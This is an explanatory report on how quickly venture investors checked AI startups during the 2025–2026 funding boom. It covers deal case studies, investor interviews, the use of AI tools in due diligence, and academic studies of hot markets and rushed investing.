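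Concentration of capital alone is weak evidence of how carefully investors check startups. An investor putting $500 million into one company can easily afford a team of engineers to test its model. But in a round with dozens of investors, each may leave the testing to someone else.

The totals can also mislead about timing. PitchBook-NVCA notes that many of the largest rounds are paid in instalments or include earlier commitments. Investors had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the second quarter, so they presumably did any checks on that part earlier too.

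The rush to invest in a few companies may still affect the rest. PitchBook-NVCA reports that the largest AI valuations influence prices at every stage and can intensify competition for shares in the most sought-after companies. Median pre-money valuations were 90% higher than in 2021 at Series A and more than twice as high at seed. Investors in ordinary startups are therefore paying boom prices even if they have plenty of time for due diligence.

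### Whether the market turned in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the S&P 500 fell 4.36% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 5.52%, partly because investors feared new limits on building data centres after the US midterm elections, according to *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜. In October, Weber, Sriram and Renbarger reported in *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (2026) that rising interest rates had hurt companies that borrow to build data centres.

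A second fall came on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest stock market listing ever. The Nasdaq dropped 5.3%, wiping out its gains for the year. Anthropic's shares fell about 9% but stayed above their offer price. These figures are from 凤凰网's *Anthropic最大IPO后股价急跌，硅谷与华尔街就AI盈利前景分歧加深* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting.

Private funding shows no clear change in direction so far. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) listed $4 billion of notable US rounds in the week to 14 November, $1.1 billion the following week and $9.5 billion in the week to 5 December. The lists cover only selected rounds, and one giant round can multiply a week's total. In Europe, funding nearly doubled in November to €11.9 billion while the number of deals fell, according to Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November*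 (2026). The increase was driven by a single $5 billion round for the AI drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs.

Quarterly totals had been falling well before November. US startups raised $267 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $146 billion in the second. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a US total of $515.8 billion for the first nine months, which implies roughly $103 billion in the third quarter if the figures are comparable. But the decline mostly reflects when a handful of companies raised money. The five largest deals made up 73% of the first quarter's total, according to PitchBook-NVCA.

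The fall in share prices is also too recent to show up in funding data. Investors who announced a round in early December had probably agreed its terms weeks before, and some would have started talking to the founders in September. Emily Zheng, an analyst at PitchBook, told Garfinkle before the listing that a weak performance by Anthropic would raise the question of whether AI companies are "wildly overvalued".

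In the previous cycle, the Nasdaq peaked in November 2021, but investors were still spending unusually little time with startups in the first quarter of 2022, and meeting hours in the phone data did not rise sharply until the third quarter. If share prices keep falling and investors react roughly as slowly this time, longer checks on AI startups would become visible around the summer of 2027.

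## Reported deals: how AI rounds have closed in days

The belief that AI rounds close in days comes from accounts of individual deals, because market totals don't show how long investors spent on any one startup. These accounts usually include the amount, the valuation and the announcement date, but rarely the date the investor first met the founders, so it is hard to work out how long the decision took.

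| Company | Round | Amount | Valuation | What investors could examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decagon | Series C, June 2025 | $131 million | $1.5 billion | A product in use at well-known companies |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Summer 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | The founder's record and few details of the product |
| Unconventional AI | Seed, December 2025 | $475 million | $4.5 billion | The founder's record and plans for AI hardware |
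| TypeSafe AI | Series A, October 2026 | $870 million | $7.5 billion | A model released 24 days earlier |
| Mirendil | Series A, November 2026 | $1 billion | $5 billion, as reported | Research results and products not yet on general sale |

These companies are not a fair sample, because founders and investors publicise deals they are proud of. Startups that raised money in a hurry and then quietly failed are mostly missing. Walker found that the typical fund was investing more slowly in 2025 than in 2021.

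### Decagon

Investors pre-empted Decagon's first four rounds, from seed to Series C, but TBPN Digest doesn't report how many days any of them took. The gaps between rounds give some idea of the pace. Sacra, a private-company research firm, dates the Series A to July 2024, the Series B to October 2024 and the Series C to June 2025. Decagon was about 14 months old at the Series B, so few of its customers could have completed an annual contract.

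Investors did have a working product to examine. According to *Investing in Decagon*, a post by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), customers including Eventbrite, Rippling, Vanta and ClassPass reported that Decagon's software resolved a significant share of their support requests. An investor explaining its own deal will choose flattering examples, but a rival could have called the same four companies to check. Decagon had also prepared a pitch deck by the time it announced its first $35 million, according to Lifeboat's *Decagon raises $35 million from Accel and A16z*, a repost of a Business Insider report.

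Some of Decagon's investors had known the company for a long time. Its founders met at a retreat run by a16z. a16z and Accel co-led the Series C, according to Cooley's *Decagon Secures $131 Million Series C* (2025), and both had already invested in the Series A. After about 11 months as shareholders, they could have made an offer in a day based on a year's figures. Three new investors joined without that history and probably relied on a16z and Accel to some extent.

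An existing shareholder is a biased judge of a startup's valuation, because a higher valuation makes its earlier shares look more valuable. But a16z and Accel also invested new money at the higher price, and they lose money on that investment if the price was too high.

By September 2025, three months after Decagon's Series C, investors were making unsolicited offers at valuations of up to $5 billion. They also offered the chief executive, Jesse Zhang, private jet rides and Ferrari track days. One investor hid a term sheet in an origami picture of Decagon's logo, and TBPN Digest reports that this worked. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas confirm in *Customer Support AI Startup Decagon in Talks to Raise at $4 Billion* that the company was discussing a round at $4 billion to $5 billion.

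One later investor, Index Ventures, had several months to decide. Its partner first met Zhang in person the summer before the firm announced its investment, according to Index Ventures' *Investing in Decagon*. Instead of a pitch deck, Zhang brought two senior sales leaders and two live cases to work through together. An investor can learn a lot about a management team that way, but Zhang chose the cases, and two cases can't show how often the software gives customers wrong answers.

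Decagon has done well by valuation, the measure investors use most. The round after its Series C valued the company at $4.5 billion, roughly tripling the value of the Series C shares on paper. In March 2026, employees could sell some of their shares at the same valuation, according to Komo's *How much has Decagon raised?*. On 1 December 2026, Exa's *How Much Did Decagon Raise?* (2026) still gave the company's total funding as $481 million, the same figure Sacra gave after the March sale. Decagon therefore seems to have gone more than nine months without announcing a new round, after raising money every three to eight months. It may not need more money. The $4.5 billion valuation does not show that earlier investors had checked the product well.

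### TypeSafe AI

TypeSafe AI's $870 million round comes closest to a documented quick deal. The company released its model, Jev, on 15 September 2026 and announced the round 24 days later, on 9 October. By comparison, software investors in the 2015–16 survey took an average of 59 days to close a deal. Co-founder Diogo Almeida said the launch video spread so widely that it attracted investors and led directly to the fast round, according to a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting (潘, *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*).

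The venture firm a16z led the round, and Sequoia Capital joined it. If a16z first contacted TypeSafe after the launch, it met the founders, decided and closed in at most 24 days. But it may have known the company for longer, because TypeSafe dates from 2024 and already had another venture firm, DCVC, as an investor. TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) doesn't mention any losing bidders.

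Jev is unusually easy to test quickly. Deutscher (2026), in *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation*, explains that it handles only three kinds of request: it answers a yes-or-no question, picks an item from a list or gives a score. An investor could take 1,000 old support tickets, ask Jev to sort them by topic and compare its answers with the correct ones. TypeSafe claims each request takes less than 0.7 seconds, so the test would run in under 12 minutes, plus the time needed to prepare the tickets.

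When Jev picks from a list or gives a score, it also gives a confidence level, which an investor can test too. Of 500 answers given with 90% confidence, about 450 should be correct. If only 400 are, the model is overconfident, and a business that relies on its confidence levels will accept too many wrong answers.

TypeSafe's claims about its customers are much harder to check. The company says that a third of the Fortune 500 use Jev, but it declined to name them. That count could include both companies with large contracts and companies where a single engineer briefly tried the model. An investor would need TypeSafe's own records to tell them apart, and even those couldn't show after 24 days whether customers would stay.

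Martin Casado, the a16z partner who joined TypeSafe's board, compared the company to Cursor, an AI coding tool. a16z backed Cursor early, and SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in 2026. That experience probably helped Casado judge quickly whether developers would want Jev. In early December, the round was less than two months old, so it was too soon to tell whether he was right.

### Mirendil

Mirendil's $1 billion round took at least six weeks, rather than days. The company, a San Francisco lab that builds AI agents to do AI research, launched in June 2026 with a $200 million seed round at a valuation of about $1 billion. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the press was covering talks about the $1 billion round in September. Mirendil announced the deal on 12 November.

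Kleiner Perkins, one of the two lead investors, had also co-led the seed round, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), so it had been a shareholder for months. Its partners had looked into the founders' earlier work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic before first investing.

Mirendil's main technical claim is that one researcher, working with AI agents, trained a competitive coding model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing (Mirendil, 2026). The company published its first results only in the three weeks before it announced the round. The reported $5 billion valuation was already under discussion in September, so investors must have seen the work privately or agreed to the price largely because of who the founders were.

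Outsiders could hardly have tested the products. The day after the announcement, Mirendil's agent platform was still open only to invited users, and its newest model was "coming soon", according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026). To check the main claim, an investor would need to run the model on coding problems it had not seen, read the computing bills, and see work logs showing how much colleagues had helped the lone researcher. The logs matter because Mirendil's business depends on agents being able to replace a team.

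Chittum gives Mirendil and TypeSafe as examples of companies that raised money in large part because of their founders' CVs. Both had shown working models by the time they announced their rounds, so neither is a clear example of raising money with only a pitch deck.

### Rounds with almost nothing to test

Business Insider's *2025 was the year of VC FOMO*, from December 2025, describes two purer cases. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab that summer while revealing little about what it would build. By December she was in talks at a $50 billion valuation, although the company had shown little growth. Eric Zelikman left Elon Musk's company xAI in September and was raising $1 billion for a new startup by December. The article doesn't say how long investors took to decide on either company.

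Naveen Rao, who used to run AI at the software company Databricks, raised $475 million for Unconventional AI, which develops chips and computers for AI. Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led the round, and Sequoia, Lux Capital and Jeff Bezos joined, according to *Key questions to stay grounded in the AI frenzy* (Oreskovic, 2025). Firms that might have bid against one another for a smaller round can all invest in one this size. That reduces the pressure to hurry but makes it easier for each to leave due diligence to the others.

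Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, said that many of his friends were raising money at high valuations before they had formally started a company. Investors in these rounds have no software, customers or accounts to check, so the most useful thing to check is probably whether the founder's previous employer could legally claim the idea or the code. A lawyer can read an employment contract in an afternoon, so investors have time for this check even in a very fast round.

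Steve Brotman of the investment firm Alpha Partners said investors pay so much anyway because it could be worth paying billions for any chance that a startup is the next OpenAI. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in September 2025. A startup with a 1% chance of reaching that value, and otherwise worth nothing, would be worth $5 billion, ignoring the wait and the shares it sells to later investors. With a 0.5% chance, it would be worth $2.5 billion.

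Unconventional AI's $4.5 billion valuation falls between those two figures. Investors can't use a technical review to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance. On Brotman's reasoning, another week of checking helps little unless it might reveal that the chance is close to zero, for example because the proposed chip can't work. Hardware engineers could sometimes tell that from the design alone.

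Das counted almost 20 companies with valuations of at least $1 billion and no revenue, and he expected some of them to fail. Joanne Chen of Foundation Capital predicted a "bloodbath" among startups whose young founders had only ever worked at AI labs.

### What investors say about the pressure

Cathy Gao, a partner at Sapphire Ventures, told Business Insider that investors were doing less due diligence to avoid missing deals. She said they were getting "less information and less face time with the team" and then had to take the deal or leave it. She called this "a little bit of a dangerous situation".

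Gao also said that investors may now get only one conversation with the founders, so they have to arrive at the first meeting ready to pitch their own firm. If that pitch takes half of an hour-long meeting, only 30 minutes remain for questions about the startup.

Her account is believable partly because it doesn't make her profession look good. But she described the market in general and didn't say how many hours of due diligence investors had cut or which checks they had dropped.

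Aydin Senkut of Felicis Ventures said in September 2025 that the most popular startups were getting 12 or 15 term sheets. He had been an investor for 20 years and was struggling to remember the last time that had happened (Mathews, 2025, *'We've never had a fundraising deck'*).

When so many investors make offers, each has another reason to check less before making its own, because most of that work will be wasted. Suppose an investor does half of the survey's 118 hours of due diligence before the term sheet and has a one-in-12 chance of winning each deal. On average, the firm then spends 708 hours on early checks for every deal it wins, or about 13 weeks of one person's time. Moving the work to the exclusivity period avoids nearly all of that waste, so an investor might leave checks until then even if founders gave everyone plenty of time.

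Mathews also reports that Chainguard, a software security company, raised $500 million across two rounds in less than a year without a pitch deck. A deck is only the founders' own summary of their business, so an investor who has seen a company's accounts and spoken to its customers can do without one.

### Fast offers after slow preparation

Investors were already deciding quickly before the AI boom. Josh Kopelman of First Round Capital said in January 2020 that his firm's average time from first contact to term sheet had fallen from 90 days in 2004 to nine. *The Importance of Speed in Venture Investing*, from the European venture firm Frontline, repeats the figure and describes how Frontline sped up its own due diligence.

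Frontline asked founders how long they would wait for another investor to finish its checks if they already had a term sheet. The longest answer was a week, so the firm designed a process it calls Swarm. When a promising deal is moving fast, all of Frontline's investors cancel whatever they can and work on that company. Four or five people then finish in a few days what would take one person several weeks. Frontline had used Swarm almost a dozen times, not always making an offer, and said it had not lost a deal by being too slow since adopting it.

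A deal can therefore take fewer days with the same hours of work. This works well for tasks that people can share. If ten customer calls take an hour each, five people can finish them in two hours.

Other checks take the same time however many people help. A trial on a customer's data from the coming month takes a month, and extra staff can't make annual contracts come up for renewal sooner. Customer calls are less informative when five people make them at once, because callers can't use what they learn in one call to choose questions for the next. A short deadline probably harms technical due diligence on a young AI company more than it harms legal review, since lawyers can divide up the contracts.

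An investor can also do the slow part of due diligence before making an offer, by following a company from its seed round or talking to its customers. a16z and Accel were well placed to do this at Decagon, as was Kleiner Perkins at Mirendil, because they were already shareholders. But the updates shareholders get may only repeat an accuracy figure the founders calculated.

Frontline also describes investors who make offers without first doing due diligence. Some hear that a startup has a term sheet and immediately make an offer, assuming that the other fund has checked the company. Others quickly send a term sheet to get an exclusivity period, then start their due diligence. They often find problems that end the deal, and the founders lose 30 to 60 days. Frontline competes with these funds and was promoting its own method, but if its account is accurate, late checks do stop some bad investments.

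Frontline sped up mainly because one of its investors reviewed the companies he had turned down. Those he had rejected for lack of time to finish due diligence had gone on to raise much more money than the ones he had funded. Judging companies by money raised favours popular ones, and a startup whose round closes in a week is already popular.

### What AI tools can check

AI tools seem to help investors complete due diligence on short deadlines, because software can read a thousand pages in minutes. The best account of how investors use them is *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026). It is based on interviews, held between May and December 2025, with 30 people at venture firms that use AI heavily, mostly in Europe and North America.

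These firms use AI to turn pitch decks, call transcripts, financial models and company documents into a searchable collection. Some tools use transaction records to calculate how many customers keep paying, or compare a startup's figures with those of similar companies. Others extract and classify contract clauses, look for signs of fraud, or find someone who can introduce the firm to other investors for a second opinion. Some firms use a program to criticise the investment memo before the partners discuss it. People still make nearly all the final decisions.

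The interviews are good evidence that AI speeds up this work, but they can't show whether quality suffers, because Hellmann and colleagues did not test how often the tools miss something. Many of the interviewees had also built or chosen the tools themselves. Still, some were frank about the tools' limits. Several firms had tried letting AI cast an informal vote on deals and found it too agreeable or too unreliable to count as an independent opinion.

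How much an error matters depends on what the tool is used to find. Suppose a startup has 400 customer contracts, 20 of which let the customer cancel at any time, and a tool finds 18 of those 20. The estimate of secure revenue will be only slightly too high. But if the tool misses the one contract under which a former contractor still owns the core code, the whole investment may be at risk. An investor would be sensible to use software to review the customer contracts and have a lawyer read the few agreements that determine who owns the product.

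The closest evidence on accuracy in Hellmann and colleagues' review is about how well investors using AI choose startups, not how well they verify startups' claims. *Data-driven investors* (Bonelli, 2025), which the review cites, found that firms using AI moved towards startups resembling past successes. These firms got better at predicting which startups would raise another round, but were significantly worse at finding those with breakthrough inventions. A fund that depends on a few huge winners could lose more by missing such startups than it gains from faster checks.

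A larger obstacle is access. Software can do some checks with public information, but the most important ones need the startup's cooperation:

| Check | What software can do from outside | What the startup has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on unseen examples | Test any product that is open to the public | Access to an unreleased product, and its training data to look for leakage |
| How much work people do | Look for clues in job adverts | Payroll, contractor invoices and system logs |
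| Ownership of code and data | Search patent and court records | Assignments, licences and employment contracts |
| Computing cost per customer | Make a rough estimate from suppliers' prices | Bills and usage records for each customer |
| Quality of revenue | Look at web traffic and hiring | Contracts, transaction files and bank statements |
| Founders' backgrounds | Search news, past companies and court records | Permission for some formal checks |
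| Customers' experience | Find current and former customers to call | A full customer list, including those who left |

In a competitive round, founders can wait until after the term sheet to provide the items in the last column. Even an investor with excellent software then has little to analyze with it when making the offer. Gao complained of getting less information as well as less time, and faster reading helps only with the lack of time. TypeSafe is a partial exception, because anyone with access to Jev could test it without asking the founders for anything else.

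Some of Hellmann and colleagues' interviewees said that startups now fill their websites and profiles with the keywords they think investors' software looks for. Some investors admire the resourcefulness, while others have added steps to verify what their software finds.

The tools may even make competition worse. Many firms buy the same data and get the same alerts, so they discover a startup at about the same time, and its founders may receive several offers in quick succession. Hellmann and colleagues expect this to shift power from investors to founders. Investors would then use the time that software saves to make earlier offers rather than more careful ones, much as happens in Bouvard and Lee's model when every firm speeds up together.

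Some interviewees said their firms avoid the most popular rounds because overpaying for them ruins a fund's returns. These firms use AI to speed up their analysis but take their time over the price and the contracts.

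## Outcome studies: whether money invested quickly did worse

Researchers can't easily tell whether those patient firms earn more than hurried ones. The obvious test would be to match startups whose investors decided within days with similar startups whose investors took months, then compare the two groups years later. No one seems to have published such a study. Researchers have instead studied booms, the hours investors spend on due diligence, and distracted investors, all of which are imperfect proxies for fast rounds.

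### More failures and bigger successes in hot markets

Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals?*, found that venture funds pay higher prices for startups when more money flows into the funds. This was true even after adjusting for differences between the companies and for share prices, and the effect was largest in the states with the most venture investment. But the price changes had no apparent connection with how well the companies eventually did. Investors in a hot market seem to have paid more for companies that were about as good as usual, which means their returns were lower even though their choices were no worse. The study's main weakness is that it was published just before the dot-com crash, so it could not include the failures that followed.

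In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 US startups to the end of 2010. The startups had all raised their first seed or Series A money between 1985 and 2004. The study compared those first funded in quarters when investors funded unusually many new companies with those first funded in quieter quarters.

| | Active quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
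| New startups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public, $ million | 376 | 200 |
| Money raised before going public, $ million | 51 | 32 |
| Patents filed in first three years (companies that went public) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Startups funded in active quarters failed more often, but those that went public were worth far more than those funded in quieter quarters. Their patents also drew more citations, so stock market enthusiasm probably doesn't fully explain the higher values. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors in hot markets back riskier and more original companies, not simply worse ones.

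It is less clear whether the bigger successes make up for the extra failures. On raw averages, each startup funded in an active quarter produced $37.6 million of stock market value (10% of $376 million), against $26 million in a quieter one. But companies from active quarters also differed in industry, how much they had raised and when they went public. After adjusting for these differences, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf find that a fairly busy quarter adds only about $54 million to a company's value compared with a fairly quiet one. Adding that to the $200 million for quieter quarters and taking 10% gives about $25 million per startup funded, almost the same as in the quieter quarters. This rough calculation ignores companies sold to a buyer, but if it is about right, investors who paid boom prices earned less.

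Experienced investors, those with at least five deals in the previous two years, had more failures in hot markets but also bigger successes. Less experienced investors also had more failures, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf couldn't detect any increase in the size of their successes.

### Why a boom is a poor test of speed

None of this shows that hurried checks caused the failures. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf counted deals and did not measure how long investors spent checking each one. In a boom, investors have less time, but they also pay more, handle more companies and choose different ones. Startups that first raised money in active quarters were also slightly younger, so there was less to check. In their research review, *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf stress that booms can change both the kinds of company that investors fund and the terms they offer,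 regardless of what opportunities are available.

Startups funded in a boom can also fail because money is scarce afterward. A startup that raised its first money in 1999 probably needed more in 2001, when little was available, and a thorough check in 1999 would not have changed that. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf leave out startups first funded between 1998 and 2000, the link between being funded in an active quarter and failing shrinks by more than half, while the link with value on going public hardly changes.

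Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf did rule out one alternative explanation, that a wave of risky new technology could attract money and also produce many failures, without the money changing anyone's behaviour. They looked at fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies largely with borrowed money. Pension funds and endowments often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so money for buyouts and money for startups tend to rise together. But the amount buyout funds raised up to two years earlier should have little to do with how risky this year's startup ideas are. When they used only the part of startup funding that moves with buyout fundraising, the pattern grew stronger. So plentiful money seems to push investors towards riskier startups.

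That still doesn't isolate speed, because plentiful money also brings more rivals and shorter deadlines. If hurried investors had merely let in more bad companies, failures would have risen but the successes would have been no bigger. But some due diligence checks lead investors to reject unusual companies that turn out to be very successful, and skipping those checks would produce both more failures and bigger successes.

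The effect of rushing due diligence depends on which checks an investor skips, as Google's funding illustrates. Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 and sold its stake for about $4 billion, according to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf. A market review at the time would have counted against Google because Yahoo and AltaVista were already established, but a test of its search results would probably have counted in its favour. A rushed investor would have lost nothing by skipping the market review if they had still tested the search results.

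(Fu and Taylor's finding that less due diligence goes with more widely spread results has a similar limitation.)

### Studies that measure the checking

The most quoted figures on due diligence come from Boeker and Wiltbank's 2007 survey of groups of angel investors, who put their own money into startups. *Busy Venture Capitalists and Investment Performance* (Abuzov, 2024) reports that investments with a lot of due diligence returned 5.9 times the money put in, while those with little returned 1.1 times.

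A gap that wide is suspect. The angels already knew how their investments had turned out when they reported their hours, and they may have remembered working harder on the successes. They probably also spent longer on companies that excited them from the start. And a few winners can dominate the average. If one of 50 equal investments returns 100 times the money, it adds two to the average multiple. The survey is consistent with the idea that diligence improves returns, but it can't establish by how much.

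*Due Diligence and Investee Performance* (Cumming and Zambelli, 2017) has better data, but on a less relevant market. It covers 178 Italian companies in which 27 private equity firms invested between 1999 and mid-2006. About two-thirds of the deals were leveraged buyouts, which rely heavily on borrowed money, and the sample excludes startups. The investors spent an average of seven weeks on due diligence. Cumming and Zambelli estimate that another four weeks was associated with twice the improvement in return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns) over the next three years.

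Investors may spend longer on better companies, so Cumming and Zambelli looked for things that changed the length of due diligence without otherwise affecting profits. One was a period of several years when Italian courts treated leveraged buyouts as illegal. Investors did shorter due diligence in that period than after the law began to change. But Cumming and Zambelli also explain that investors in that period looked for companies whose managers and minority shareholders wouldn't sue them. If this led them to choose different companies, any later difference in profits could come from that choice rather than from the shorter checks, which makes the very large estimated effect hard to trust.

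Their other main result is that due diligence was associated with better performance when the investment firm's own managers did most of it. They found no significant benefit when lawyers, accountants or consultants did most of it, and on one measure of profit, companies that accountants had examined did worse. Cumming and Zambelli suspect that outside advisers have weaker incentives and know less about what suits the investor. Another possibility is that investors call in accountants when the books already look bad.

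For AI startups, this is a reason to be wary of treating a purchased report as equal to the investor's own work. It isn't evidence against hiring an engineer. Someone on the investment team can read accounts, but often nobody there can test a model.

Wangerin's 2019 study of company takeovers, which found that acquirers did less due diligence under competitive pressure, also found that deals with less due diligence were followed by lower profitability and more write-downs of goodwill (the part of the price above the value of the target's identifiable assets). This suggests that short checks can be costly. But acquirers under pressure may also have paid too much, which can lead to a write-down even if their checks missed nothing. Wangerin also measured due diligence by the time taken to reach and complete a deal, which is a crude measure because a slow regulator or an argument over price can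 also delay a takeover.

### Due diligence changes the startup too

If companies do better after a thorough check, the investor may have picked better companies, or the check itself may have improved them. None of these comparisons can separate the two explanations. Gonzalez-Uribe and colleagues could do so in the UK seed fund experiment because they studied applicants the fund turned down.

*Failed Venture Capital Fundraising Campaigns and Startup Growth* (2022), an earlier draft by González-Uribe, Klingler-Vidra and colleagues, describes the method in more detail. The fund assigned three reviewers to each application more or less at random, and some scored more generously than others. One startup could therefore go through due diligence while an equally good one did not, purely because different reviewers had read their applications.

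Startups that went through the fund's due diligence raised about £142,000 more from other venture investors over the next two years. Informal meetings with the fund had no such effect. During due diligence, founders had to answer detailed questions about their sales plans and the profit on each customer. Their startups later used more kinds of software in their own products. The draft found no reliable effect on survival, but the 2025 version reports more closures, so the finding on growth seems more secure than the one on closures.

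The experiment covers one fund whose partners deliberately coached applicants. Its findings apply mainly to startups near the borderline, and a popular AI company with a dozen offers is far from it. Still, they suggest that fast rounds can hurt founders in a way that doesn't affect investors, because founders who raise money after a single friendly conversation miss hard questions that might have improved the company.

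It also means studies like Cumming and Zambelli's may overstate how much due diligence helps investors choose. Part of the measured benefit could come from managers fixing problems that investors' questions exposed.

### What distraction costs an investor

Abuzov's study comes closest to showing what happens when an investor has too little time. When a startup goes public, the venture partners on its board help choose the banks, meet shareholders and set the price, which can take up most of their attention for about three months. Abuzov looked at the new investments those partners made during that time.

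The sample covers 13,201 first-time US investments by lead investors, made by 3,255 partners from 1990 onwards. In 404 of them, the partner had taken another company public in the previous 90 days. Because a deal takes around 83 days to close, these partners would have been judging the new startup when they were busiest.

About 30% of all the startups went public or were sold for at least the total amount invested. Those chosen by a busy partner were 9.3 percentage points less likely to do so, a drop of nearly a third. Their value at the listing or sale, as a multiple of the money invested, was 18.8% lower.

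Abuzov compares the deals each partner made while busy with the same partner's other deals, and with deals by other partners in the same industry, state and quarter. A boom can't easily explain the gap, because everyone in the comparison was investing in the same market. The deal's price can't easily explain it either, because the outcome is whether the startup went public or was sold, whatever the investor paid.

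The timing also fits, because deals that closed in the six months before the listing, or between three and six months after it, were about as likely to succeed as any others. The drop in the likelihood of success was 15 points for partners who had never taken a company public before and 7 points for those who had. Helping to sell a company, which takes less work, had no clear effect.

Busy partners did no worse when they joined a round that someone else led, presumably because the lead had done the work. This is some of the best evidence in favour of proxy due diligence. They also did no worse when they put more money into companies they already knew, which supports quick decisions by existing shareholders, such as a16z and Accel at Decagon.

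But the result rests on only 404 deals, many from the dot-com years. Abuzov also uses "screening" to mean everything an investor does before investing, from finding startups to negotiating, so the busy partners may have checked companies as carefully as ever but missed the best ones because they had stopped going to meetings. Trevisany and Hultquist (2021), in a student thesis called *The Impact of Busyness on Venture Capital Screening*, studied a different distraction, sudden trouble in an industry where a fund already had investments, and found no effect on how the fund's companies turned out. That kind of trouble probably distracts partners less than a stock market listing does.

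A distracted investor also differs from a hurried one. A partner busy with a listing can spare only an occasional hour, whereas a firm that wants to win a competitive round can take five people off other work for three days, as Frontline does. Abuzov's figure probably overstates the harm from a short deadline when the firm adds people to meet it, but may understate the harm when the firm skips the work.

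### Tiger Global

The best-known example of fast investing is Tiger Global, which closed 354 venture deals in 2021, almost one a day. It sometimes reached a term sheet within 48 hours, according to TDK Ventures. At the survey average of 118 hours of due diligence per deal, 354 deals would take about 16 people a year at 55 hours a week, not counting any deals the firm examined but lost.

Tiger Global researched companies in advance, sometimes with consultants' help, so that it could make an offer soon after the first conversation. In other deals it followed well-known venture firms and relied on their checks. It also didn't ask for a board seat, which saved time and appealed to founders.

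In October 2021, near the market's peak, the firm launched a $12.7 billion venture fund, which invested in roughly 250 startups. By December 2022, more than 170 of them had fallen in value. In November 2023, the fund reported a paper loss of 18%.

That figure is three years old and came early in the fund's life, and the AI boom may have raised the value of some of the fund's companies since. More importantly, even if the loss is accurate, it wouldn't show that Tiger Global had checked too little, because the very high prices it paid could also have caused the loss.

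Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of ten startups, and every winner eventually sells for $400 million while the rest become worthless. In this example, less thorough due diligence reduces the number of winners from two to an average of 1.5.

| | Share of each company | Winners out of ten | Money back per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal price, full checks | 20% | 2 | $1.60 |
| Normal price, thin checks | 20% | 1.5 | $1.20 |
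| Double price, full checks | 10% | 2 | $0.80 |
| Double price, thin checks | 10% | 1.5 | $0.60 |

In this example, doubling the price reduces returns twice as much as missing a quarter of the winners. A fund that has lost about a fifth of its money could have chosen its companies as well as ever but overpaid for all of them. To distinguish overpayment from poor selection, we would need to know how many of Tiger Global's startups failed or turned out to have misled investors, compared with startups that raised money at similar valuations in the same months from slower firms. A fall in valuation isn't enough evidence, because the valuations of good companies fell too.

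The two effects overlap, because checking is partly how an investor finds out what a company is worth. Suppose a startup reports $10 million of annual recurring revenue and investors value it at 50 times that, or $500 million. If the contracts support only $6 million, the same multiple gives $300 million. An investor who didn't read the contracts has overpaid by $200 million, which will look like a pricing mistake even though reading them would have prevented it.

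Tiger Global's practice of not taking board seats also makes it harder to isolate the effect of investing quickly. An investor on the board may notice within months that a product doesn't work and press the founders to fix it. If Tiger Global's companies do turn out worse than others, part of the reason may be this lack of oversight after the investment.

### Small first investments as a substitute for checks

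Light checking can be defensible when an investor puts in a small amount at first and invests more only if the company does well. The company's early performance then serves as due diligence, and is arguably a better test, because customers are harder to fool than a visiting investor.

Abuzov reports that Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argued in 2018 that venture investors were moving toward "spray and pray", which means spreading their money across a large number of startups. Starting a software company had become much cheaper once founders could rent computers from services such as Amazon's instead of buying them. According to González-Uribe and colleagues, investors who take this approach have less contact with each founder and so less chance to help.

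How well this works depends on the size of the first cheque. If a $200,000 technical review would catch half the bad companies, an investor putting $250,000 into the startup with an 80% chance of failure would avoid an average loss of $100,000, which is less than the review costs. At $1 million, the review would save an average of $400,000 and be worth doing, as long as no rival took the deal in the meantime. For a lead investor putting in $100 million, the average saving would be $40 million.

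The investor also has to learn something between one investment and the next. If the second round is as rushed as the first, the investor has made two investments without checking either. Decagon raised its Series B three months after its Series A, and Mirendil was discussing its second round about three months after announcing its first, which leaves little time to learn from customers.

Waiting also costs money. If the startup does well, its valuation may triple by the next round, and a dollar will then buy a third as many shares. An investor who is confident from the start would rather buy more early, which is partly why large funds push for large first rounds.

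So the defence hardly applies to a $475 million seed round like Unconventional AI's. By the time customers can show whether the product works, the company may have spent most of the money. In their work on financing risk, the risk that later funding will become unavailable, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain that a large sum up front protects a startup against a later shortage but reduces the value of the investor's option to stop. An AI hardware company may need that protection, because a chip can take years to develop. But the larger the first payment, the more the investor needs to find out before making it.

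The cost of computing and the competition for well-known founders probably explain the size of such rounds in a boom better than fear of a later shortage does, because investors in a boom usually expect money to remain available. A founder with several offers can ask for enough money to avoid fundraising for two years, and an investor who proposes to pay a tenth of it now and the rest after a successful test is likely to lose the deal.

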